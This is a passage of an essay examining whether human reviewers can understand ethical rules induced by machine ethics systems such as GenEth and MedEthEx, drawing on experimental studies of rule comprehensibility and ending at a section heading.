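# Can human reviewers understand ethical rules induced by machines?

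## What an induced ethical rule looks like and what it means to understand one

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that studies machines that take ethical considerations into account when choosing what to do. Researchers have generally either built an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, into the machine or had it learn from particular cases that people have already judged. A few of these learning systems use ethicists' verdicts to induce a set of explicit rules that fits on a printed page and ranks one course of action above another.

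The designers of these systems give readability as a main reason for building them this way. An ethicist, a regulator or an expert in the field where the machine will work should be able to read the rules, check them and object before anybody relies on them. Whether these reviewers can do so depends on how many rules there are, how people handle "and", "or" and numbers, and what counts as understanding.

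### From judged cases to a principle

Anderson and Anderson (2014) described GenEth, a program that questions an ethicist about one type of dilemma at a time and turns the answers into rules. They used it in four domains (reminding patients about medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving) and worked through the driving example in the paper. In that example, a driver is speeding, straying out of lane or about to hit something, and the ethicist has to decide whether it is better for an automated system to take control of the car or leave the driver alone.

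A *feature* is anything about an action that bears on its ethics, such as harm, benefit or respect for somebody's autonomy. GenEth records it as an integer whose sign shows whether the feature is present (positive) or absent (negative) and whose size shows the degree. Each feature has a corresponding *duty*, either to maximise the feature (respect for autonomy) or to minimise it (harm). The duty also has an integer, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if the action violates it. An *action* is a list of these integers, one per duty. This is a drastic simplification, because the program treats two actions with the same numbers as ethically identical. If an ethicist gives contradictory verdicts on two such cases, the ethicist has to add another feature or a wider range of degrees.

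A *case* compares two actions. GenEth takes the duty values of the action the ethicist prefers and subtracts those of the other action. The resulting *duty differentials* show how much more or less the preferred action satisfies each duty. Suppose a driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing on the road ahead. The driving example has five duties, in this order: prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep within the speed limit, and prevent imminent harm to persons. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The ethicist prefers taking control, so the case enters the case library as (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). Taking control is two points better on staying in lane, two worse on autonomy, and equal on the rest. Each judgment supplies two examples, because GenEth also swaps the actions to get a negative case, (0,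 −2, 2, 0, 0), in which the first action is not the preferable one.

The whole case library for the driving example has six entries.

| Case | Situation | Preferable action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object ahead; driver moves into a clear lane | Leave driver alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Driver drifts in and out of lane, nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
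| 3 | Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave driver alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | Hay bale ahead, vehicle close behind, no room to change lanes; driver starts to brake | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | Driver far over the speed limit with no apparent excuse | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | Person ahead, no room to change lanes, driver has not begun to brake | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

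GenEth generalises from cases using inductive logic programming (ILP), a form of machine learning that produces a set of logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. It starts with a principle that ranks every action above every other, which amounts to calling them all equal. It then raises the lower limits on the duty differentials until the principle covers no negative cases, and adds another clause when raising them would exclude a positive case.

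In the first driving case, GenEth had to raise only one lower limit, and only by one. The ethicist had named three duties, with differentials between −2 and 2. The positive case was (0, 0, 2) and the negative case was (0, 0, −2), where the third number is autonomy. GenEth separated them by raising the limit on autonomy from −2 to −1, then stopped. Under the resulting rule, an action can be slightly worse than the alternative on autonomy and still count as preferable, although nobody had judged a case like that. Anderson and Anderson want a rule no more specific than its cases require, because such a rule also gives provisional verdicts on cases that nobody has tried.

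The finished product is a *principle*, and its general form is:

$$
p(a_1,a_2) \leftarrow (\Delta d_1 \ge v_{1,1} \wedge \dots \wedge \Delta d_m \ge v_{m,1}) \;\vee\; \dots \;\vee\; (\Delta d_1 \ge v_{1,n} \wedge \dots \wedge \Delta d_m \ge v_{m,n})
$$

The expression $p(a_1,a_2)$ is true when action $a_1$ is ethically preferable to action $a_2$. Each bracket is a *clause*, and each inequality inside it is a *condition*. $\Delta d_i$ is the differential of duty $i$, and $v_{i,j}$ is the *threshold* for duty $i$ in clause $j$, the lowest differential that satisfies the condition. A clause applies only if all its conditions hold, but $p(a_1,a_2)$ is true if even one clause applies. Logicians call this arrangement, an "or" of "ands", disjunctive normal form.

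From the six driving cases GenEth induced five clauses. One action is preferable to another if, comparing it with the other, at least one of these holds:

1. staying in lane ≥ 1
2. prevention of collision ≥ 1
3. prevention of imminent harm ≥ 1
4. keeping within speed limit ≥ 1 and prevention of imminent harm ≥ −1
5. staying in lane ≥ −1 and respect for driver autonomy ≥ −1 and keeping within speed limit ≥ −1 and prevention of imminent harm ≥ −1

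The printed principle has nine conditions. It leaves out another sixteen because their thresholds are at the lowest possible value and exclude nothing. The full version would have twenty-five, one for each duty in each clause.

Anderson and Anderson also summarize the rule informally: staying in one's lane is important; collisions (damage to vehicles) and harm to persons should be avoided; and speeding should be prevented unless the driver may be speeding to save a life. This is a fair summary of what the ethicist cared about, but it differs from the clauses in two ways. First, it omits driver autonomy, which is at stake in all six cases. Clause 5, the only clause that mentions autonomy, is also the only one that covers Case 1. Second, "important" is much weaker than clause 1, under which a one-point advantage in lane-keeping is sufficient regardless of the other four duties.

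The approach began in medicine with MedEthEx, which Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) presented in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. MedEthEx advises health workers whose patient has refused a recommended treatment on whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision. It is based on W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which are obligations that bind unless a stronger one overrides them. Ross relied on intuition to determine which duty prevails in a conflict, and the learned principle was meant to supply a procedure for deciding. The system learned the principle from four judged cases out of eighteen possible ones, and the result had four clauses over three duties (avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy). Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, later ran the approach on a simulated and a physical robot.

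Some induced ethical rules contain no numbers. In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi had an ILP system learn when a customer-service reply is unethical. Under one learned rule, a reply is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan (say, "environmentally friendly") that is not relevant to the customer's request. They doubt that anyone can really grade duties on a scale from −2 to 2. Their rule is easier to read than clause 5 of the driving principle, but somebody has to judge what is "sensitive" and "relevant" in each reply before the rule can run.

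### The claim that people can read and audit the rules

Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, call principles "comprehensive and comprehensible declarative abstractions" that represent the ethicists' consensus in an "auditable way". In their 2014 paper, they contrasted principles with support vector machines, statistical classifiers that separate examples by a boundary in a space of numbers. They conceded that such models can handle duties that don't combine as a simple sum, but said the models' explanatory power is "next to nil". Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, make the strongest claim, that learned hypotheses are logic programs, "so they are comprehensible by humans".

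There is a serious case for symbolic output, because a reviewer who reads the driving principle is reading the decision procedure itself. Each step in applying the principle is a comparison of small whole numbers, which anybody can do by hand. With an opaque model, the usual alternative is to fit a simpler model to its behaviour afterwards and read that instead, but Dyoub and colleagues point out that the simpler model is often unfaithful to the original.

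A principle also lets a reviewer trace an odd verdict to the clause that applied, and from there to the case that gave rise to the clause. If the car takes control from somebody driving far above the limit, the reviewer can trace the decision to clause 4 and then to Case 5, and can then argue about Case 5, which is an ordinary ethical question about a speeding driver. The representation also makes disagreement among ethicists more precise. In Anderson and Anderson's account, ethicists may differ over which features matter, the degree to which a feature is present, or its relative weight, and the representation shows which of these they disagree about. A team that finds a fault can correct the case or add another and run the learner again.

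The links between cases and clauses need to be checked. Anderson and Anderson take them from a graph that the program draws, and pair Case 1 with the fourth clause and Case 5 with the fifth. The arithmetic on the printed clauses gives the reverse, probably because the program's display lists them in a different order. The slip is trivial, but an auditor who relied on the text would look at the wrong case.

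The most readable alternative to ILP's rules would be a weighted sum, with one number for the importance of each duty, but the Andersons report a formal proof that fixed linear weights cannot capture the relations between the duties they studied. ILP also needs few examples, which suits a field where cases with an agreed answer are scarce. With a library of six cases, the reviewer can read all the evidence along with the rules. MedEthEx is the best example of the approach. Anderson and colleagues sum up its four clauses in a sentence that a doctor could take to an ethics committee: a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if there is any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good.

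These arguments establish that people can inspect the rules, but not that those who do will correctly understand what the rules do. Neither the 2014 nor the 2015 paper reports a test in which anyone read a principle and then answered questions about it. Anderson and Anderson judge, from their own reading, that a decision tree induced from the same driving cases would be "less perspicuous" than their clauses. They may well be right, but they know the rules better than any outside reviewer will.

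### Michie's criteria and a way to measure comprehension

Machine learning researchers have distinguished symbolic form from human understanding since 1988, when the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie proposed three grades of learning system. A *weak* learner predicts better as it receives more data. A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form. An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches its hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than they would have after studying the data alone.

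ILP systems such as GenEth meet the strong criterion by construction, because clauses are symbols. But nobody can tell from the output alone whether they meet the ultra-strong criterion. That criterion turns explanation "into an empirical question", as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) puts it. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) says the user has to understand the hypotheses "and their consequences". This wording suits ethics particularly well, because a reviewer who can recite clause 1 of the driving principle but has no idea when it would steer a car understands little of the rule.

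For thirty years the criterion had no agreed test. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues supplied one in 2018 in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, based on school comprehension tests in which a child reads a passage and then answers questions on it. They define the comprehensibility of a rule set for a given population as how accurately, on average, people from that population, "after brief study and without further sight", can use the rules to classify new material drawn at random from the domain.

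The wording makes comprehensibility a property of a rule set together with a group of readers, so a principle may be comprehensible to logicians but not to nurses. Comprehensibility is also a matter of degree, and it is tested on new material, so remembering the training cases doesn't improve the score. Drawing that material at random is a problem for ethics, because people who misread a principle only in one rare situation will score almost as well on average, even though that may be the situation in which somebody dies. An assessment of reviewers therefore needs to consider how serious their errors are as well as how many they make.

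The closed-book requirement is also stricter than a reviewer's real situation, since an auditor can consult the rules while working. Muggleton and colleagues did not always apply it. Their experiment on family relations mainly tested whether rules are easier to understand when an additional intermediate concept makes them more compact. In that experiment, the page with the first question showed the rules again.

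Their test of the ultra-strong criterion used invented chemistry. The participants, 43 cognitive science students with a good background in logic and in Prolog, a logic programming language, saw lists of observations about two types of reaction and some test results showing which pairs of substances were linked by an "exothermic" chain. The true rule had four clauses of two conditions each. Together they required a chain of exactly two reactions, of either type, from one substance to the other. Of the 22 students who had to work out the rule, one succeeded. The other 21 then answered an average of 1.76 out of seven questions correctly. After they saw the clauses that an ILP system had learned from the same data, they averaged 5.24 on an equivalent test. A separate group of 21, who saw the learned clauses without first looking for the rule, averaged 4.33. The difference between the two groups'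 scores after seeing the clauses was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence for the designers' side. Students who could not learn the concept from examples could use it once they had the rules, and the improvement was large. But these students had training in logic and were working from four short clauses without any numbers, and they still got between a quarter and two fifths of the questions wrong. The comparison with ethics is loose, because the chemistry rules required people to trace a path through an intermediate substance and the driving principle does not. The driving principle, however, has thresholds, negative numbers and a clause with four conditions, and an ethicist on a review board may never have seen Prolog.

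In a later experiment, reported in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people to play a game equivalent to noughts and crosses, using explanations generated from rules that a machine had learned. Compared with people who received no explanation, they learned significantly better when the rules were short and easy to carry out in the head, but did significantly worse when the rules were not. The rules were symbolic in both conditions, so on this evidence, it does not follow from rules being symbolic that they are "comprehensible by humans".

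Ai and colleagues describe the difference as a cognitive window with two bounds, one on the complexity of the rule set and one on how much a person must keep in mind while executing it. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) recalls Michie's similar idea of a "human window", defined by the brain's limits on storage and computation. The harmful effect may not carry over to ethical principles of the GenEth type, because they don't require looking several moves ahead as game strategies do. In either case, it matters how much a reader must hold in mind at once.

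### Three reading tasks

A single accuracy score doesn't show exactly what people can do with a set of rules. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three tasks. It uses decision sets, which are lists of rules whose parts are in disjunctive normal form, much like GenEth's clauses. In a *simulation* task, participants see the rules and an input and predict the output. In a *verification* task, they also see a proposed output and say whether it agrees with the rules. In a *counterfactual* task, one part of the input changes, and they say whether the output also changes.

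The driving principle illustrates the differences. Suppose a driver is slightly over the limit, and taking control is one point better on the speed limit, two points worse on autonomy and level on everything else. To simulate the principle, a reader goes down the list and finds that clause 4 applies, because 1 ≥ 1 on speed and 0 ≥ −1 on harm, so taking control is preferable. The reader must also run the comparison the other way. Leaving the driver alone is one point worse on speed and two points better on autonomy, which satisfies clause 5. Each action is therefore preferable to the other, which in GenEth's scheme means that they are equally good.

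A verification question on the same case might be whether taking control is strictly better. To see that it isn't, the reviewer has to find that clause 5 applies in the opposite direction. A counterfactual question might be what changes if the driver goes a little faster, so that the speed differential is two points instead of one. Leaving the driver alone now scores −2 on speed and clause 5 no longer applies, so the one-point change turns a tie into a requirement to take control. Someone who works through this on paper will not find it difficult, but someone who glances at the principle and finds it sensible will probably miss it.

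Researchers still use these tasks, including for systems that are not based on logic. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) uses simulation and counterfactual simulation and adds a "forbidden features" task about whether a model relies on information it should not use, which is close to something an ethics reviewer would want to know. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies counterfactual simulation to language models. As a control, the predictor first guesses the model's answer to the changed question without an explanation and then with one, and the explanation gets credit only for the improvement.

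That control matters more for ethical rules than for most others. A decent person will say "take control" when a driver is about to run somebody over, even without reading the principle. If the principle gives the same verdict, that answer will wrongly count as comprehension. Lage and colleagues avoided the problem by using rules about the food preferences and medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could bring prior knowledge to the questions. A test of an ethical principle can hardly use such an invented subject without removing the ethics. It can, however, concentrate on cases where the principle and common sense give different verdicts, or compare readers with people who answer the same questions without having seen the rules.

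### Understanding is not approval

A reviewer may find a principle plausible, like its layout or agree with its verdicts, and still be unable to use it correctly. A reviewer can also understand a rule perfectly and reject it. Studies of readable models have often confused these reactions with understanding. Lage and colleagues observe that researchers commonly appeal to the face validity of their results, in effect to the feeling that the output makes sense. In their own experiments, they separately measured accuracy, response time and how easy participants found the explanation to use.

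In machine ethics, agreement with a system's verdicts is the easiest thing to mistake for comprehension of its rules, because agreement is what the field tends to measure. Anderson and Anderson evaluated their principles by asking ethicists to judge dilemmas and counting how often their answers matched the system's. This is a sensible test of the verdicts, but it doesn't involve reading the rules' clauses, and the ethicists could have produced the same result if the system had been a support vector machine.

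A reviewer has to do more than read the rules accurately. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) separates intrinsic tasks, such as verification, from extrinsic ones. In an intrinsic task, the reader checks an output against the rules. In an extrinsic task, the standard lies outside the rules, such as whether the explanation helps a person see when the system is going to make a mistake. Auditing an ethical principle is extrinsic in this sense, but it requires the intrinsic skills, because somebody who misjudges what a clause does cannot reliably say whether the clause is wrong.

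For a principle of the GenEth kind, a competent reviewer has to be able to do four things:

- Apply a clause. This means subtracting the duty values in the right direction and checking every condition, including the ones with negative thresholds.
- Predict the verdict of the whole principle, which takes all the clauses and both directions of comparison.
- Spot a wrong clause, that is, one that fits every case in the library and would nevertheless give verdicts that ethicists reject. Logic alone is no help with this; the reviewer needs ethical judgment and a correct reading at the same time.
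- See what the principle permits in cases that nobody entered.

Muggleton and colleagues' definition and the three reading tasks are directly relevant to whether a reviewer can apply a clause and predict a verdict. They are much less relevant to whether a reviewer can find wrong clauses and unforeseen permissions, because the reviewer then has to come up with the test case as well as the answer.

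The driving principle shows how much that can matter. Suppose a driver has swerved out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would steer the car back into the lane and into the pedestrian. Taking control is two points better on the lane and two points worse on autonomy. It is also two points worse on harm, if the ethicist scores the danger as in Case 6. Clause 1 depends only on the lane score, so it applies and makes taking control preferable. Clause 3 applies in the other direction and makes leaving the driver alone preferable too, so the principle ranks the two actions as equal. The ranking would be the same if the harm were scored at four points instead of two.

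Anderson and Anderson warn that a principle induced from so few cases does not cover everything one would expect of a driving system, and that more cases would probably refine it. For example, adding the swerve as a seventh case would force GenEth to tighten clause 1. But a reviewer who follows the gloss and takes clause 1 to mean that staying in lane is important has no particular reason to think of the swerve.

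## Longer clauses and more of them

An induced principle can grow by gaining clauses or by gaining conditions inside its clauses. The MedEthEx and driving principles, with four and five clauses, are both small. In experiments, people take longer over bigger rule sets. It is less clear that they make more mistakes, and people sometimes find a longer rule more convincing than a shorter one that does the same job.

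### What an extra line costs

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports the most careful measurements. It is the published version of the preprint that set out the simulation, verification and counterfactual tasks. The researchers wrote every decision set by hand so that they could change one property at a time. Each line linked circumstances to a conclusion, for example that an alien in a certain mood wants either spices or vegetables with grains. A dictionary on the same screen listed which foods were spices and which were grains.

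Lage and colleagues ran six experiments, testing three kinds of complexity in two settings, the aliens' recipes and the aliens' medicines. In the two experiments on size, the decision set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each conclusion had 2 or 5 terms. Every participant answered 18 questions, one for each combination of size and task. The other four experiments varied either how many new concepts the rules defined or how often the facts of the case recurred in the rules. For each experiment, the researchers recruited 150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, and told them to put accuracy first and speed second.

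The table gives the estimated effects. The times include only correct answers.

| Change | Extra seconds, medicines | Extra seconds, recipes | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 | Not significant |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 | Not significant |
| One more newly defined concept | 6.0 | 5.9 | Not significant |
| One more repetition of the facts of the case | 1.9 (not significant) | 0.9 (not significant) | Not significant |
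| Counterfactual instead of simulation question (size experiments) | 21.0 | 13.7 | Much lower |

Going from 2 lines to 10 therefore added eight or nine seconds. Repetition added little or no time, which is mildly reassuring for the driving principle, where prevention of imminent harm appears in three of the five clauses. An earlier version of the work, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, used only verification questions, with 2, 6 or 10 lines, and also found that the number of lines mattered much more than repetition.

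The preprint and the published paper both state that lines and output terms had a significant effect on response time only in the recipe experiment, but the tables show a significant effect only for medicines. The p-values for medicines are below 0.0001, while those for recipes are 0.003 and 0.038. With 66 tests in the table, the correction that Lage and colleagues applied requires a p-value below about 0.0008, so only the results for medicines pass. The error matters little because the estimates are similar in both settings.

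The flat accuracy is harder to interpret. Lage and colleagues think that because their instructions required people to be right, people responded to any difficulty by taking longer. The estimates suggest that going from two output terms to five would cut the odds of a right answer by roughly 30 percent, but the drop could be due to chance. In the pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that time pressure made accuracy much worse, because people preferred to guess when time was running out. A reviewer who has to sign off many principles by the end of the week may be working in conditions closer to those of the pilot studies than to those of the main experiments.

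The type of question mattered far more than the size of the rule set. In the size experiments, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were about a quarter of the odds for a simulation question with medicines, and less than a fifth with recipes. A counterfactual question also added as much time as 14 to 18 more lines would have. Reviewers have to ask counterfactual questions to find the point at which a verdict flips, as it did when the speeding driver went slightly faster.

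### Readers who passed the practice questions

Lage and colleagues kept 367 of the 900 people they recruited. Participants had two chances to answer a set of three practice questions correctly. The analysis excluded those who failed both times, along with six who took more than five minutes on a single question. Many of the excluded 59 percent were probably rushing to collect their $3, so that figure doesn't measure how many people cannot read rules. But Lage and colleagues also acknowledge that the rule sets were hard for lay people, and that they wanted participants who already had some competence with logical structures.

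An ethicist or a nurse on a review board has more reason to try than a crowd worker does, and can be trained. But the results describe people who could already do the task. They don't show how size affects readers who find logical rules difficult, and size may well matter most for those readers.

Nobody saw more than ten lines, either. The driving principle and the MedEthEx principle are well within that range, so their number of clauses alone is no reason for concern. Beyond ten lines, the estimate of one second per line is a guess. It implies that a principle of a hundred clauses would take only about a minute and a half longer to apply than a principle of ten, which seems too short for someone working through all hundred in both directions.

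One second per clause is probably too low even for a short principle of the GenEth kind. In the size experiments, each fact of the case appeared three times in the rules regardless of the number of lines, so readers could skip most of the additional lines. They can't skip clauses in the driving principle, because every case has a differential for every duty and any clause might apply. To show that one action is strictly better than another, a reader has to find a clause that applies and then check that every clause fails in the opposite direction. With $n$ clauses, this takes at least $n+1$ comparisons. Case 2, the drifting driver, needs the minimum of six. Case 1, where the driver moves into a clear lane, needs fourteen if the reader takes the clauses and conditions in their printed order, because the only clause that applies is the last and longest.

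Lage and colleagues lengthened the conclusions of their rules rather than the conditions, because people could quickly scan the conditions for relevant words but had to process the whole conclusion. In the driving principle, every clause has the same conclusion, and the reader must work through the conditions. About two seconds per output term may therefore be the better estimate of the time an extra condition adds, although each condition in an ethical clause also requires comparing a number with a threshold.

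### Tables, trees and the path to an answer

Size did affect accuracy in an earlier experiment. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) tested decision tables, trees and rules on business students who had no experience with any of them. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. With larger models they made more mistakes, took longer and felt less confident, although the effect was weaker in some parts of the study. Students did better with decision tables in which each case matches exactly one entry than with trees or rules.

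Huysmans and colleagues suggested that models beyond some threshold of complexity are of little practical use. If so, a straight line fitted to rule sets of 2, 5 and 10 lines would not reveal that threshold. Their students were novices, which may explain why they were less accurate with larger models, while Lage and colleagues' screened participants were not measurably so. The studies also used different models and tasks, which could also explain the difference.

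Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, distinguished the size of a whole model from the size of the part a reader needs. In a classification tree, each fork is a question and each end point, or leaf, is an answer. Each path from the top to a leaf amounts to one rule, with one condition per step. Their survey had 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves, which sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds. Of the 69 respondents, 52 answered every question, including 26 students and 19 data-mining experts.

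Path length mattered most. When respondents classified an animal, a longer path through the tree significantly increased their time in 13 of 18 comparisons and their reported difficulty in 16 of 18. Additional leaves had a weaker effect, and only when the question was not trivial. This makes sense because someone following one path can ignore the rest of the tree.

Accuracy depended heavily on the task:

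| Task | All respondents | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 99% | Errors about three times as frequent as experts' |
| Check a statement against the tree | 96.0% | Similar to students | Similar to experts |
| Say which attributes would have to change, stay the same or not matter for a different class | 87.7% | 96% | 83% |
| Discover an unusual property of a class, such as a bird that does not fly | 72.8% | 89% | 64% |

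The discovery task resembles auditing most, since the respondent has to find something in the model that nobody has pointed out. Piltaver and colleagues found that the number of leaves mattered most in this task, because respondents had to scan the whole tree. Clause length therefore seems to matter most to a person checking a single verdict, while the number of clauses matters more to a person looking for surprises in the whole principle. A GenEth-style principle has no branches to lead the reader to the right clause, so the number of clauses matters for single verdicts too.

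The gap between experts and students suggests that it matters who tests an ethical principle. An ethicist who knows a great deal about dilemmas may still read a tree or a set of clauses as the students did. The computer scientists who design such systems will tend to read trees and clauses as the experts did, so they will underestimate how hard these are to understand.

### Rule count and rule length as measures

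Designers of learning algorithms commonly measure interpretability by the number of rules and conditions, and write programs that keep both low. Some evidence supports this. Piltaver and colleagues had respondents rate the difficulty of eleven trees, and the number of leaves correlated at 0.97 with the average rating. More than 90 percent of respondents also found a tree with 4 leaves more comprehensible than one with 10.

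But a set with fewer rules can have more conditions in total. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) includes two sets of rules for recognising poisonous mushrooms, learned from the same data with different search methods. One has eleven rules, nine of which have a single condition, such as a foul odour. The other has seven rules, most of them with between four and seven conditions. Both cover all 3,916 poisonous mushrooms in the data and no edible ones. The second set has fewer rules but nearly three times as many conditions in total, 35 against 13.

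An ILP system for ethics faces the same choice. GenEth favours general clauses, so each tends to have few conditions, but it may need more clauses. Someone who wants to check verdicts quickly would probably prefer short clauses. It is harder to say which form would suit a reader who has to remember the whole principle. None of these experiments compared two equivalent rule sets of this kind by having people apply them.

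In *A Parametric Model of Cognitive Complexity for Symbolic Knowledge-Based Decision Systems*, Sabbatini (2026) calls rule count, rule length and tree depth coarse proxies and proposes a finer measure. His model starts with the internal structure of each rule, including how many conditions it combines, how hard each type of condition is to interpret and how many alternatives an "or" creates. It then adds the number of rules and the effort of reading them in a fixed order. In an ordered list, a rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so understanding the twentieth rule means keeping the first nineteen in mind. GenEth's clauses are unordered, so reviewers avoid this extra effort. Users of Sabbatini's model can also set their tolerance for each source of complexity.

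This is a sensible list of what makes rules hard, but Sabbatini tested the model by calculating scores for a set of knowledge bases, not by measuring how people performed with them. He also leaves out some things that matter for ethical principles, including the precision of the numbers in rules and whether rules overlap or conflict. Such conflict produces ties in the driving principle. For now, the plain counts have more experimental support than the refined score, but a low count should not be taken as evidence that a particular reviewer will understand a particular principle.

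### Why a longer rule can be more convincing

People asked for their opinion of models do not always prefer the shorter ones. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) showed students pairs of trees and rule sets and asked which was easier to understand. (Fürnkranz and colleagues report 100 students, Piltaver and colleagues 50.) The students preferred the smaller models when the subject was contact lenses, which they knew little about, and the larger ones when it was labour contracts, which were more familiar. Allahyari and Lavesson suggested that the additional steps had helped the students follow the decision. However, the students gave only their opinions, so the result does not show that they could use the larger models more accurately.

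Experts can have the same preference. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which doctors rejected rules from a decision tree because they were too short. The doctors preferred a statistical model that displayed the weight of every attribute for and against the diagnosis. Ethicists might likewise object to clause 1 of the driving principle, which decides the matter on lane-keeping alone. Their objection would be reasonable, because a driver may leave the lane to swerve around a pedestrian.

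Fürnkranz and colleagues set out to measure this preference directly. They distinguish comprehensibility, which they define much as Muggleton and colleagues do, from *plausibility*, the likelihood that a user will accept a rule as an explanation. In five experiments, they collected 2,958 judgments from 390 crowd workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. In the experiment on length, 258 workers compared 158 pairs of rules, each matching a shorter rule with a longer one that covered a similar number of examples. The workers said which rule seemed more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. The rules were about topics that people could follow without being able to tell which rule was true.

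The table shows the correlation between rule length and preference, measured by Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means workers tended to prefer the longer rule. The last column comes from the follow-up experiment on the word "and". Fürnkranz and colleagues focused their analysis of that experiment on the two subjects in which workers had at first preferred longer rules.

| Subject of the rules | Pairs | First experiment | With added questions about "and" |
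|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 0.05 (not significant) | – |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 0.20 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Film ratings | 32 | −0.01 (not significant) | – |
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People did not significantly prefer shorter rules in any subject area, and in two they preferred longer ones. The strongest result comes from 84 people judging only ten pairs of rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues acknowledge that they had no expert participants, and a worker with no stake in a rule about mushrooms is a poor substitute for an ethicist considering when a car should override its driver. Still, the result undermines the assumption that people automatically prefer shorter rules.

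One possible reason is that some people misread "and". In logic, adding a condition with "and" can make a rule apply to fewer cases but never to more. In ordinary English, "and" can also combine two groups, as when someone invites friends and colleagues to a party and most of the guests are only one or the other. People who read a rule this way will think that a longer one covers more cases.

To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues gave a second group the same pairs along with screening questions in which one rule contained two conditions that could not both be true, so the right answer was to prefer the other rule. Among the workers who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. Misreading therefore seems to explain only part of the preference.

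The screening weakens the test because it changed who took part as well as what they understood. The share of workers who failed the entry quiz rose from 11 to 31 percent for cities and from 13 to 44 percent for mushrooms. The questions may have removed careless workers in general, who may like long rules for reasons unrelated to how they understand "and". The failure rates also show that Fürnkranz and colleagues, like Lage and colleagues, had to turn away a large share of ordinary readers to get a group that read rules as logic requires.

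Extra detail can persuade even when readers don't misread it. In a 1983 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. Eighty-five percent of them thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail fitted their picture of her. Conditions that fit what a reader already believes may make a rule more persuasive in the same way.

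In another of their experiments, Fürnkranz and colleagues had workers rate how relevant each condition or attribute was to the outcome. For mushrooms, a rule's plausibility rose with the relevance of its most relevant attribute (τ = 0.27) but not with the average relevance of its attributes (−0.11). For cities, both measures correlated with plausibility at about 0.3. For traffic accidents, neither measure had an effect. One condition that looks important may be enough to make a rule convincing. A longer rule has more chances to include such a condition, and adding others can't lower the relevance of the most relevant one.

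This explains how a rule can be slower to use but easier to accept. Applying it requires checking every condition, but someone judging whether it sounds right only needs to recognise something important in it. Clause 5 of the driving principle, for example, mentions lane-keeping, autonomy, speed and imminent harm, and looks like a careful weighing of all four. But each threshold is −1, so the clause applies even to an action that is one point worse than the alternative on all four duties, and on collisions as well. The other clauses favour the alternative, and the principle therefore ranks the two actions as equal even though one is worse in every respect.

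A reviewer's approval of a long clause is therefore weak evidence that the clause is right, unless the reviewer has also worked out what it permits. Objecting to a clause because it is too short is similarly weak evidence that it is wrong. The objection to clause 1 is sound because of the swerving driver, not because the clause has only one condition.

Telling reviewers how much evidence supports a clause may not correct these impressions. For the film rules, Fürnkranz and colleagues told one group of workers how many films each rule covered and what share of them it classified correctly. The share influenced the workers' preferences (τ = 0.24) but the number of films did not, even though a high share of a few films means little. In the driving principle, every clause is right about all the cases it covers, but four of the five clauses cover only one case each. If reviewers behave as these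 workers did, they will be influenced by the clauses' perfect accuracy and pay little attention to how few cases they cover.

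## How people read "and", "or" and "unless"

Counting clauses and conditions leaves out how a principle joins them. The clauses of the driving principle are joined by "or", so any one of them is enough to favour an action, however badly that action does on the other duties. Clause 1 favours staying in lane and hitting somebody, because that is two points better on lane-keeping. Clause 3 favours swerving and sparing them, because that is four points better on harm. The principle therefore treats the two actions as tied.

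### How often the principle prefers both actions

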